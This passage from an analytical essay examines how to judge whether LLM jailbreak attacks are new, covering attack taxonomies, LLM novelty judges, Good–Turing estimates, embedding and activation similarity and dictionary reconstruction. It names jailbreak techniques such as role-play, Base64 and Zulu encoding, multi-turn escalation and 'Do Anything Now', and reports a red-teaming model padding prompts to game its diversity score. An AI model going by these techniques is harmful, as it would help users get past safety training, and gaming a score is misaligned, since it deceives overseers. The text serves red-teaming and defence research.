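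A fairer test would freeze the taxonomy at some date and then classify later attacks. The audit has enough data for this, since 239 of its papers with attacks date from before 2025 and 624 from afterwards. Another option is to delete a category that everyone agrees is distinct, such as attacks that waste a model's computing time, and reclassify its members. If the software reports that they fit nowhere, an empty list of leftovers is some evidence that the taxonomy covers the attacks in the papers. If it moves them into neighbouring categories, the list would probably have been empty whatever the papers contained.

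There are already hints that the second result is likely. The software made 16 errors in the 200 classifications experts checked, and in two of them it assigned a category to something that wasn't an attack. The auditors may still be right that their taxonomy has no gaps, but their review of the 161 is very weak evidence for that.

### The rule of one category per attack

The MLCommons taxonomy is much smaller, with 17 categories at its finest level. They belong to four families:

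- Perturbation changes the wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to ignore its rules or adopt an unrestricted persona.
- Composition and ordering exploits how the parts of a prompt are arranged.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assigns every attack to exactly one of its 17 categories, based on the attack's "dominant mechanism". Xu and colleagues do the same with their seven types of jailbreak.

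Labelling each attack only by its dominant category makes sense for a benchmark. If two organisations put the same attack in the same category, they can compare success rates by category, and they don't count any attack twice. But the rule is badly suited to disputes about recombination, because it doesn't record which techniques an attack combines. Suppose someone puts an encoded request inside a role-play story. If the reviewer decides that role-play dominates, the attack looks like every other role-play attack in the record. Seventeen categories can form 136 pairs, but a record with one label per attack can't show which pairs anyone has tried.

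Some combinations are missing from the record because Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that mix several techniques when none clearly dominates. They plan to deal with these in a later version. Their fourth family includes some tricks of arrangement, such as alternating safe and unsafe passages, but it doesn't record which other techniques an attack combines. The audit has the same difficulty on a larger scale, with two of its 507 categories set aside for composite attacks. Listing every component an attack needs is better for judging novelty, and the single label can be kept for statistics.

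The MLCommons method is stricter and forbids catch-all categories. If an attack doesn't fit any existing category, the reviewers write down what is different about it, propose a new branch, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and then reclassify the whole collection to see whether the branch helps.

Searching for other examples keeps the reviewers from giving every oddity its own category. But the first attack of a new kind has no other examples yet, so the reviewers could decide that it is an isolated case and merge it into an old branch. A dated list of unplaced attacks would avoid this. An attack could stay on the list until a second example turned up, and the record would still show who found the first one.

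### Asking a language model whether an attack is new

Reading thousands of papers is slow, so one option is to give a language model the list of known techniques and ask whether a new technique is on it. Pu and colleagues built this question into their defence. They broke 13 jailbreak methods down into 21 basic manipulations, such as translation, re-encoding and placing a request in a fictional scenario. They then trained a model to explain which manipulations a suspicious prompt uses.

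In the second stage of training, the model receives rewards for good answers. Whenever it names a manipulation, a second language model compares the name with the list of 21 and labels it "Known" or "Novel". A "Novel" label can earn the first model a bonus, which is meant to encourage it to look beyond the list. The second model's labels therefore affect what the defence learns.

The finished defence did well in the researchers' tests, but we can't infer from that how often the judge was right. A bonus for unusual answers might help even if many of those answers were old manipulations under new names.

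The judge's threshold for novelty is also vague. The judge is told to answer "Novel" only if the manipulation cannot be "reasonably mapped" to anything on the list. Because the list includes entries as broad as "style change", a lenient judge could map almost any manipulation to an existing entry, while a strict one might label many prompts novel.

People also have trouble with this. Pu and colleagues treat FlipAttack as using manipulations that their list doesn't cover, and describe one of its methods as adding noise to the left side of the text. But the list has entries for reversing text and for adding noise. They may have had a finer distinction in mind, but a judge would need to know about it, and the list's short descriptions don't explain it.

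Two easy tests would measure how good such a judge is. In the first, a tester removes one manipulation from the list, shows it to the judge, and checks whether the judge answers "Novel". In the second, the tester describes a manipulation still on the list in unfamiliar words and checks whether the judge answers "Known". Anyone who relies on the judge should report both error rates, because a judge that always gives the same answer would make no errors on one of the tests.

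Until then, a language model is more useful for finding possible precedents than for showing that none exist. A person can check any precedent the model finds. If it finds none, it could have missed an obscure one, since the attacks Gemini missed in the audit were obscure.

### Are new attacks running out?

If most new attacks recombine old ones, the supply of new components may be drying up. The audit seems to offer some support, since its novelty rate fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to about 18%, where the auditors say it stabilised. The half-yearly figures are less tidy. (The table leaves out early 2023, which has only three papers.)

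| Period | Papers | Mentions | Novelty claims | Share of mentions | Novelty claims per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
| Early 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

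The rate reached its lowest point in late 2024 and has risen in each period since, so "about 18%" is the average of a fall and a recovery. About half of the fall happened because papers began to mention more attacks, 8 each instead of 6. The number of novelty claims per paper has barely changed, while their total number has grown fivefold. The last row covers just over three months because the auditors stopped collecting on April 10, 2026.

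A share of mentions is the wrong measure. As a field ages, its papers have more earlier work to cite, so the share can fall even if researchers invent things as fast as ever.

Ecologists have a better tool for this kind of question, the species-accumulation curve. A researcher trapping insects plots the number of species found against the number of insects caught. The curve climbs steeply at first, when almost every insect is of a new species, and flattens as repeats become common. For attacks, each newly reported attack corresponds to an insect and each type of attack to a species. The slope at any point is roughly the chance that the next attack will be of a new type.

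The Good–Turing estimate gives that chance from a single sample. If n is the number of attacks in the sample, and f1 is the number of types that appear exactly once, then:

chance that the next attack is of an unseen type ≈ f1 / n

Suppose a reviewer sorts 200 attacks into types and finds 30 types with only one attack each. The estimated chance that the next attack is of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. This works because an attack removed at random from the 200 has a 15% chance of being the only one of its type, which would leave no match among the other 199. If the next attack comes from the same source as the others, its chance of being a new type should be about the same.

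If each new attack has probability p_i of belonging to type i, the average chance that the next one belongs to an unseen type is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all types. The average value of f1/n is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is nearly the same when n is large. The method needs no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are.

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the idea while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. By then Good had forgotten Turing's original argument and had to supply another. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites related work on subjects including software testing and the number of words Shakespeare knew.

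The estimate is unreliable in small samples. *An interpretable Good--Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which is about when to stop a computer search, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early. Similarly, a reviewer who sorts 20 attacks and finds no type that appears only once could conclude too early that there are no more types to find.

One larger problem with applying the method to attacks is that the estimate depends on how finely the reviewer divides them into types. If every different wording counts as a type, all 200 attacks are unique and the estimate is 100%. If the reviewer uses five broad types that each contain many attacks, no type appears only once and the estimate is 0%. The 15% comes from some level of detail in between. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to the situations a machine-learning system will meet in use, also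 treats the definition of a "species" as a key step. Someone who wants to show that attacks are running out can always get a plateau by making the types broader, so the reviewer should choose the types before counting.

A plateau can also appear because the sample contains only what researchers chose to study, and 84% of the audit's mentions concern getting past a model's safety training. If hundreds of groups work on role-play, the curve for their papers will flatten, but that is little evidence about the areas they ignored. Only 49 of the audit's papers discuss service disruption, for instance. Real attackers also have good reason to look for something that existing defences don't cover, so the next attack isn't a random draw from the literature.

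New products create new targets. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of the audit's distinct attacks aimed at a model's safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Chatbots that only produced text had no tools to hijack, so a sample of attacks on them couldn't have predicted much about attacks on agents. It would help to draw a separate curve for each target and restart it when a new kind of product appears.

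The audit's errors could make its novelty rate too low or too high. Gemini tends to miss unfamiliar attacks, so the true rate could be higher. The auditors reply that steadily worsening recall wouldn't explain the rise since 2024, and that a paper usually describes its own attack prominently, which makes it hard to miss. But researchers have an incentive to call their attacks novel, which inflates the rate.

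These figures are therefore not good evidence that new attacks are running out. A narrower claim might still be true, for example that researchers have found most of the ways to jailbreak a text-only chatbot with a single message. Researchers could test that claim by fixing categories in advance and counting how many types of attack appear only once, though even a convincing result wouldn't apply to agents.

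### Attack T against the record

Suppose Attack T, the invented translation exercise spread over several turns, became public on June 1, 2026. The audit's collection stops on April 10, so a reviewer who starts with the audit still has to search the seven weeks after that, including the forums and code repositories that the audit never covered.

The existing catalogues are confusing to apply to T. The MLCommons taxonomy excludes attacks that take more than one turn, so T's absence from it is not evidence that T is new. Xu and colleagues have a category for multi-turn attacks, which includes the 2024 attack Crescendo, but filing T there would leave the translation exercise out of the record. In the audit, T could plausibly go in several places but would normally be assigned to only one.

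The list of 21 manipulations might mislead a language model judging T in two ways. It has no entry for spreading a request over several turns, so the model could call T novel because of that component, which is T's most familiar one. The model would also probably match T's use of translation to the list's translation entry, even though that entry covers translating text to avoid detection and T uses translation as an excuse.

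It is better for the reviewer to list the components that T seems to need and look for each one separately. Crescendo is a clear precedent for spreading a request over several turns. For the translation exercise, two people should independently compare a short description of how it works with the known fictional and hypothetical settings. If both find a match, the critic's claim that T is not new in technique holds for the record as it stood on June 1. If one of them insists that a language exercise is a different kind of excuse from a story, they have a real disagreement about the category's boundaries and should report it with the verdict.

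A base rate won't settle that disagreement. The 15% from the Good–Turing example would be a fair starting guess for an attack nobody had examined, but the reviewer now knows a good deal about T. The reviewer can't learn from the catalogues whether the two components do something together that neither does alone.

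## Measuring an attack's distance from known ones

Two people might never agree on whether the translation exercise in Attack T counts as a known fictional setting. A computer can compare T with thousands of earlier attacks and will give the same answer every time. The usual method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and measures how close the lists are. This is quick and good at finding near-copies, but the embedding model determines which features make texts count as similar, and those features seldom reflect the attack technique.

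### From two texts to one number

The reviewer runs the new attack and every attack in the record through the same embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The reviewer then compares the new attack x with each known attack y by cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

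The known attack with the highest score is the nearest neighbour. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on creative writing by language models, defines a text's novelty as its distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from the closest reference text. The last step is to compare the nearest neighbour's score with a threshold.

This invented example uses embeddings of three numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. The new attack's embedding is (6, 2, 3), which has length √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. The embeddings of the three known attacks also have length 7, so we divide each dot product by 49.

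| Known attack | Embedding | Dot product with the new attack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, −2, 3) | 36 − 4 + 9 = 41 | 0.84 |
| B | (2, 3, 6) | 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 | 0.73 |
| C | (3, −6, 2) | 18 − 12 + 6 = 12 | 0.24 |

The new attack's nearest neighbour is A, with a similarity of 0.84. The new attack counts as known if the threshold is 0.80 but as new if it is 0.85.

The software in *One Model, Many Modes* processes at most 8,192 tokens and discards the rest, so a similar setup could miss the part of a long conversation that makes the attack succeed.

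### Novelty scores in automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Programs that do this automatically tend to repeat themselves, so their designers often reward them for novelty. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks. A tenth of the agent's score is for novelty, measured as the share of new prompts whose similarity to their nearest neighbour is below 0.85.

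The comparison covers only prompts from the previous three rounds, which is sensible for keeping a search moving. But a technique that went unused for four rounds could count as novel when it returned, and one from a 2023 paper would count as novel the first time the agent used it. The agent's most inventive products were eight prompt builders that each combine two or more of the starting techniques. Gautam and colleagues call the results structurally novel, but a result that adds nothing beyond those techniques is still a recombination, whatever its score.

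A reviewer needs a measure closer to the score in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures an attack's distance from the starting prompts and from patterns in public benchmarks. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) reports separate distances from the attack's own starting prompt and from the nearest starting prompt.

Programs also learn to exploit such scores. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI researchers found that their attacking model could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts. A person could also pad an old attack to make it look new. One rival method in the paper scored 0.08 for diversity, against 0.02 for plain reinforcement learning, yet its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human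 eye".

### Setting the threshold

A threshold borrowed from another paper means little, because embedding models spread their scores differently. The reviewer should set one using pairs of attacks that people have already judged. Suppose two experts agree on 100 pairs that share a technique and 100 that do not, and the reviewer scores them all. These results are invented:

| Threshold | Same-technique pairs that score below it (missed matches) | Different-technique pairs that score above it (false matches) |
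|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 61% | 3% |

No threshold makes both error rates low, so the reviewer has to report both. Someone searching for precedents may prefer 0.70, since a person will read the matches anyway, but rejecting duplicates automatically requires a much lower rate of false matches.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the threshold. If every same-technique pair is also about the same topic, the error rates will look excellent but be a poor guide to harder cases. The set should include pairs that share a technique but differ in topic or language, and pairs that share a topic but differ in technique. The experts' labels will also contain errors, since the experts in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* often disagreed about narrow categories.

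A distance measure with a low error rate on pairs can still label a new attack as known, because the attack is compared with every entry in the record. With 1,000 known attacks and a false-match rate of 3%, a completely new technique would get about 30 false matches on average, and one is enough for it to count as known. The reviewer should therefore also run the deletion test suggested for taxonomies, which removes a known technique from the record and checks whether it comes out as new.

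A search program can also find texts that pass a loose similarity threshold without meaning the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used GCG to search for rewordings of a question that make a model give false answers. With a cosine threshold of 0.75, the search appeared to succeed every time on one of the models, but 93% of the rewordings failed a stricter check that each text implies the other. Ordinary pairs of attacks would probably fail less often, since nobody has searched for pairs that pass the threshold despite differing in meaning.

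### Same topic, different trick

Suppose the known attack is a role-play story in English that asks for instructions for picking a lock. The reviewer compares it with four others (the scores are again invented):

| Other attack | Same technique? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a locksmith's supervisor and asks for the same instructions | No | 0.88 |
| Uses the same story to ask about forging a cheque | Yes | 0.61 |
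| The original story, translated into Zulu | Yes | 0.35 |
| The original story, written in Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits) | Yes | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.80, all four verdicts on technique are wrong. The first attack looks old because it is also about locks. The others look new, although the story is the same in each. (Translation and encoding are techniques too, so the last two attacks add a second known trick to the first.)

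*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It reports average similarities of 0.81 for GCG, 0.14 for translation into Zulu and 0.12 for Base64, apparently between the original request and the finished attack. GCG leaves the request readable, which would explain its high score. If so, the score reflects how much of the request is still visible and does not show which attack was more original.

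Diversity scores have the same weakness. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that pursuing diverse embeddings may not produce diverse attack styles or kinds of harm.

Some of these failures are easy to fix. The reviewer can translate and decode every attack before embedding it, and record the original language or encoding separately. Replacing the harmful request with the same placeholder in every attack removes much of the effect of topic. A different embedding model can also help. *RedTopic* (2025) used embeddings from a safety classifier instead of a general text model, in order to measure topic and ignore phrasing. A reviewer interested in technique needs embeddings that capture phrasing and ignore topic.

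The OpenAI researchers removed topic mathematically. They had noticed that their attacking model kept asking for satirical opinion pieces, each about a different harm. They embedded the attack goals, worked out which directions in the space those goals span, and subtracted that part from every attack:

style part of x = x − (projection of x onto the goal directions)

In the three-number example, suppose the first number represents topic. Removing it lowers the new attack's similarity to A from 0.84 to 0.38 and raises its similarity to B from 0.73 to 0.99. B is now the nearest neighbour, which might change the verdict. When the researchers rewarded their model for differences in style alone, its style diversity averaged 0.48, compared with 0.38 when they rewarded overall difference, though results varied a lot between training runs. "Style" here means whatever is left after removing the goal,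 so it includes tone and length as well as technique.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results for some learned embeddings. This happens when training fixes only the dot products between two sets of vectors, such as users and films. Multiplying one coordinate by 3 for every film and dividing it by 3 for every user leaves those dot products unchanged. But it moves two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. If an embedding model is trained on cosine similarity itself, this rescaling would change the values that training fixes.

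Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argues that cosine captures only linear relationships. Ai's alternative gives a perfect score whenever the numbers in two embeddings rise and fall in the same order, and it matched human judgements better than cosine did across 11 embedding models. Those judgements were about whether sentences mean the same thing, so a measure that matches them better might make the locksmith error worse.

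### Looking inside the model

A text embedding usually comes from a different model than the one under attack. The alternative is to compare the target model's own activations on each prompt. If a Base64 request and an English one produce similar activations, the target may be handling them the same way even though the text looks different.

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, and ran them through Mistral-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. They recorded each prompt's last-token activations at layer 15 and plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Prompts from different papers overlapped substantially, which Kang and colleagues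 took as a sign of "shared model-native adversarial behaviors".

They tested whether this was useful for choosing training data. They kept the 25 most important directions, which preserve 73% of the variance, and picked prompts spread out in that space by repeatedly adding the prompt farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. They trained one copy of the model to refuse these prompts and another to refuse a random selection, then gave both copies 2,000 harmful queries from each of two test sets.

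| Prompts used for training | WildJailbreak: spread out | WildJailbreak: random | Combined-skills test: spread out | Combined-skills test: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 refusals | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The spread-out selection did better at all six training sizes on both tests, but never by much. At 100 prompts, it produced 37 more refusals on WildJailbreak, a gain of under two percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 27 refusals, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The consistency across sizes and tests is more convincing, though Kang and colleagues give only one result for each size and no spread over repeated runs.

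Their conclusion also goes further than their test. They say that coverage of activation space works better than surface categories, but their jailbreak experiment compared it only with random selection. They didn't test whether 100 prompts chosen by technique, or by spread in a text embedding, would do as well. They did compare activations with text embeddings on mathematics problems, where groups based on text embeddings were no better than random data, but that result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

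### Why overlap doesn't mean sameness

The plot is poor evidence that the 32 papers discovered far fewer than 32 attacks, although that may be true.

Projecting data onto fewer dimensions never moves points farther apart. Two prompts that are far apart on a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the full space, but two that overlap on the plot may differ greatly in directions it leaves out. Suppose each of the 32 papers had its own tight cluster of prompts, equally far from all the others. These clusters would span 31 dimensions, each with an equal share of the variance. A two-dimensional plot would keep 2/31 of the variance, about 6%, and the clusters would overlap even though no two were alike. Twenty-five dimensions would keep 25/31, or 81%. So the 73% that Kang and colleagues report is not evidence that the families have merged.

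Other ways of plotting the data can mislead too. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) notes that t-SNE, a popular method that tries to keep neighbours together, can also place distant points side by side. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives one example where the method draws two easily separated groups, plus one awkwardly placed point, as a shapeless blob, and another where it draws nearly equidistant points as two neat clusters.

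*TERM* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defence, shows a plot in which some families form clusters and others overlap, but does not treat it as evidence about the original space. In *SALLIE* (2026), text attacks overlap with harmless text on a PCA plot of last-token activations. Overlap on a plot therefore does not show that two attacks are the same, since even attacks and ordinary requests can overlap.

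A fairer test would measure distances in the full space instead of on the plot. For each prompt, a researcher could find the nearest neighbour among prompts with a different harmful request, then count how often that neighbour comes from the same paper. With 32 equally large families, this would happen about 3% of the time by chance. A rate near 3% would support Kang and colleagues' reading, and a rate of 60% would count heavily against it.

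The measured distance can also depend on which token's activations are compared. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the last token of the input, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. *COSMIC* (2025) also uses these final formatting tokens, because they carry little of the prompt's content and are where the model prepares its first word.

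Kang and colleagues chose the last token because they wanted to capture the decision to comply or refuse. That suits their training experiment, but it makes overlap hard to interpret. Two successful attacks may have close last-token activations simply because the model is about to comply with both.

*HARC* (2026) measured how three known attacks affect a model's internal signals for harm and for refusal while the model reads the prompt. "Do Anything Now" suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. PAIR did roughly the reverse, and CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task, suppressed both. A defence that relies on the harm signal could therefore catch "Do Anything Now" and miss the other two.

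Zhao and colleagues' evidence is limited because the prompts in their grouping experiment were plain requests with no jailbreak applied, as they explain in a LessWrong post with the same title as their paper. They examined jailbreaks separately and found that the refusal signal was generally low, while the harm signal stayed high for some jailbreaks.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers to predict from the final token whether each attack would succeed. Accuracy on an attack left out of training typically averaged under 70%, and was often worse than guessing. If the final token recorded only a general decision to comply, a classifier trained on some attacks should have worked on the rest. The researchers conclude that different attacks rely on different features of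 the prompt. So the final token probably contains more than that decision, and attacks differ even there.

The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the classifiers transferred consistently better. Kang and colleagues also used a Mistral model, so the overlap they saw may be smaller in models with stronger safety training.

Even models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and compared which prompts broke each one. When two models shared an initial training run, their results correlated at 0.984. When the initial training used the same data but a different random seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of the different-seed pairs.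 They measured refusals rather than activations, but their result is a good reason to repeat any activation comparison on several models before generalizing about an attack.

### What near and far are worth for Attack T

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Near in text | The record contains a similar wording or topic | The techniques differ but the request is the same |
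| Far in text | The wording is new | Translation, encoding, padding or a new topic |
| Near in last-token activations | The model is about to respond in a similar way | Different weaknesses lead to the same response |
| Far in activations | This model processes the prompts differently | Language, length or topic |

This method is best suited to testing the claim that T is new in wording. To set the threshold, suppose the reviewer pairs 50 known attacks with rewordings of them and finds that 95% of the pairs score above 0.83. T's nearest neighbour scores 0.74, below the 0.83 threshold, so the claim holds.

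That neighbour is a role-play about the same harmful topic, so the match is little evidence about technique. After putting the same placeholder request into every attack, the reviewer finds a different neighbour, a fictional language lesson. This is a useful lead for the critic who says T's technique is old, because a person can now read the two attacks side by side. Crescendo, T's multi-turn precedent, may not appear near the top of either list, because spreading a request over several turns changes how an attack is arranged but barely changes its wording.

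Activations could help the reviewer assess the claim about vulnerability if the reviewer reads them at the end of the user's instruction on every turn, as well as at the final token. If known translation attacks set off the model's harm signal and T never does, T may be exploiting something else. The reviewer would still need to test T against real defences to find out.

The critic can also fairly object that a large distance doesn't prove an attack is new. If T's embedding were the sum of two known attacks' embeddings, equal in length and at right angles to each other, its similarity to each would be only 0.71. T would count as far from every attack in the record even though it contained nothing new.

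## Rebuilding an attack from known parts

Sparse reconstruction can detect combinations that a nearest-neighbour comparison misses. The reviewer looks for a few known components that add up to the new attack, rather than for one earlier attack that resembles it.

A critic who correctly calculates that three known techniques account for 90% of an attack may still be wrong to conclude that the attack isn't new. The 90% applies to a list of numbers made from a description of the attack, not to the attack itself.

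### From descriptions to weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and collect the attacks that were public before it.
2. Write a short description of how each attack works.
3. Turn each description into an embedding and subtract the average embedding, so that whatever all the descriptions share doesn't count.
4. Learn a dictionary from the results. A dictionary is a fixed set of vectors called atoms, and the hope is that each atom stands for one known component, such as role-play.
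5. Treat the new attack in the same way, then find a weighted sum of a few atoms that comes close to it.

The last step means choosing the weights z that make this total as small as possible:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the new attack's vector, D is the dictionary with one atom per column, and z has one weight for each atom. Dz is the weighted sum of the atoms, or reconstruction. The first term is the squared distance between the attack and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by λ, a number the reviewer chooses. Every nonzero weight increases the second term, so most weights end up at exactly zero.

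To learn the dictionary in step 4, software minimises the same total over all the old attacks, but adjusts the atoms as well as the weights. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) explain in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* that adjusting both at once is hard, but adjusting one while the other stays fixed is much easier. Software therefore usually alternates between the two. Mairal and colleagues also limit each atom's length to 1, because otherwise very long atoms with tiny weights would make the penalty meaningless.

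Three results matter for a novelty claim:

- The number of active atoms is the number of weights that aren't zero.
- The residual is x − Dz, the part of the attack that the reconstruction leaves out.
- The explained variance is 1 − ‖x − Dz‖² / ‖x‖², or the share of the attack's squared length that the reconstruction captures.

A larger λ generally gives fewer active atoms, but Mairal and colleagues note that no formula links the two directly, so reviewers find a suitable λ by trying several values. They should choose it using old attacks and then keep it fixed, because a critic who tries ten values on the disputed attack can report whichever makes it look most familiar.

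### Why the dictionary needs a cut-off date

If the data used to learn the dictionary includes the new attack, one atom may align exactly with it and reconstruct it perfectly on its own. Including later imitations causes the same problem, which is worst for the most influential attacks because they have the most imitators. For example, a dictionary learned from today's literature would make GCG look unoriginal.

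In *Online ℓ1-Dictionary Learning with Application to Novel Document Detection*, Kasiviswanathan, Wang and colleagues used a cut-off to find new topics in the news. They learned a dictionary from past articles, scored the next batch by how badly the dictionary reconstructed it, and only then added that batch to the dictionary. They tested this on 9,000 news stories from 1998 that people had sorted into 30 topics. A story counted as novel if its topic had not appeared before.

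The method distinguished novel stories from familiar ones fairly well, but not reliably enough to settle a dispute about novelty. Given one randomly chosen story of each kind, it gave the novel story the worse reconstruction score about 77% to 79% of the time, depending on the version, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers measured error by squared distance, as in the formula above, this fell to 68%. They argue that squared distance suits text badly because a few words can suddenly become very common in the news and produce a few huge errors. Their preferred version adds up the absolute errors instead.

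They also had an advantage that a reviewer of attacks lacks. They built their vectors from word counts, so a word that no earlier story had used got its own coordinate, which no atom could account for. An embedding has a fixed number of coordinates, so an unfamiliar idea has to share them with familiar ones.

The cut-off should apply to the descriptions too, as far as possible. A language model trained on papers from 2026 may describe a 2023 attack using ideas that nobody had then.

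### An example in four dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms, which point along the first three axes of a four-dimensional space. They stand for role-play, encoding and spreading a request over several turns. No known attack has anything along the fourth axis. The new attack is

x = (0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0.37)

and its squared length is 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.137 = 0.997.

Because the atoms are at right angles, we can find each weight separately. Each weight is the attack's coordinate minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0, so role-play and encoding are active. The penalty makes both weights too small, so it makes sense to use it only to choose the atoms. Refitting their weights without the penalty gives 0.7 and 0.6.

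| λ | Weights | Active atoms | Explained variance | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.05 | 3 | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 2 | 35.1% | 85.3% |
| 1.3 | 0.05, 0, 0 | 1 | 6.8% | 49.2% |

Two atoms therefore explain about 85% of the attack. The third adds only one percentage point, and no combination of atoms can explain more than 86.3%, because every atom is zero on the fourth axis.

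The 0.37 on the fourth axis may reflect an unusual tone in the description. But it could also represent the one thing that makes the model comply, with the role-play and encoding being incidental. The explained variance is 85% in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the calculation alone.

### A small share of the variance can do most of the work

A component that holds little of the variance in a language model's internal vector can still have a large effect on the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's internal vector for a concept into a small component, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped the small component for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59%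 of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, the second concept appeared there in only 5% of trials.

Conversely, in work by Braun and colleagues that the survey covers, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on behaviour after the first token.

Residuals aren't necessarily noise, either. Sparse autoencoders are neural networks that learn a dictionary for a model's activations and a quick way to find the weights on its entries. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what they leave out. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the residual from the original activations. When reconstructions replaced the real activations in the model, the part that was harder to predict still caused a proportionate share of the drop in performance.

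All three results concern activations, so their percentages don't carry over to descriptions of attacks. Gurnee and colleagues also used proprietary models, and the survey found no replication. But these findings do show that explaining most of the variance isn't enough to explain why something works.

### Whether the atoms are techniques

The critic also assumes that an atom labelled "role-play" represents role-play. The software only finds directions that reconstruct the data efficiently, and a person names them afterwards.

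The survey describes a test of this by Korznikov and colleagues, who made artificial data from 3,200 known directions and tried to recover those directions with dictionaries of 3,200 atoms. Two popular methods explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the atoms. Another method recovered 99.9% of the true directions under similar conditions. With real attacks, nobody has a list of the true components to check against.

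Some failures come from the record itself. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every multi-turn attack in the record also uses a fictional setting. The dictionary may contain one atom for both, and a new attack that uses several turns without fiction will seem to match it. Atoms that point in nearly the same direction also cause trouble, because the software can swap one for another with almost no effect on the reconstruction.

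A reviewer can catch some of this by reading the attacks that use each atom most heavily and asking a second person to name the atom independently. Alternatively, the reviewer can make the atoms by hand, for example by averaging the descriptions of all known role-play attacks. Hand-made atoms have clear names, but they depend on somebody's choice of categories.

### Atoms that are attacks

The idea is on firmer ground with images. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, built a dictionary in which each atom is a pattern of small changes to a picture's pixels. To attack a picture x, they add a weighted sum of a few patterns, Dv, with the weights v chosen for that picture. The atoms and weights minimise the sum of this cost over the training pictures:

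λ₁‖v‖₁ + λ₂‖Dv‖² + H(f(x + Dv), t)

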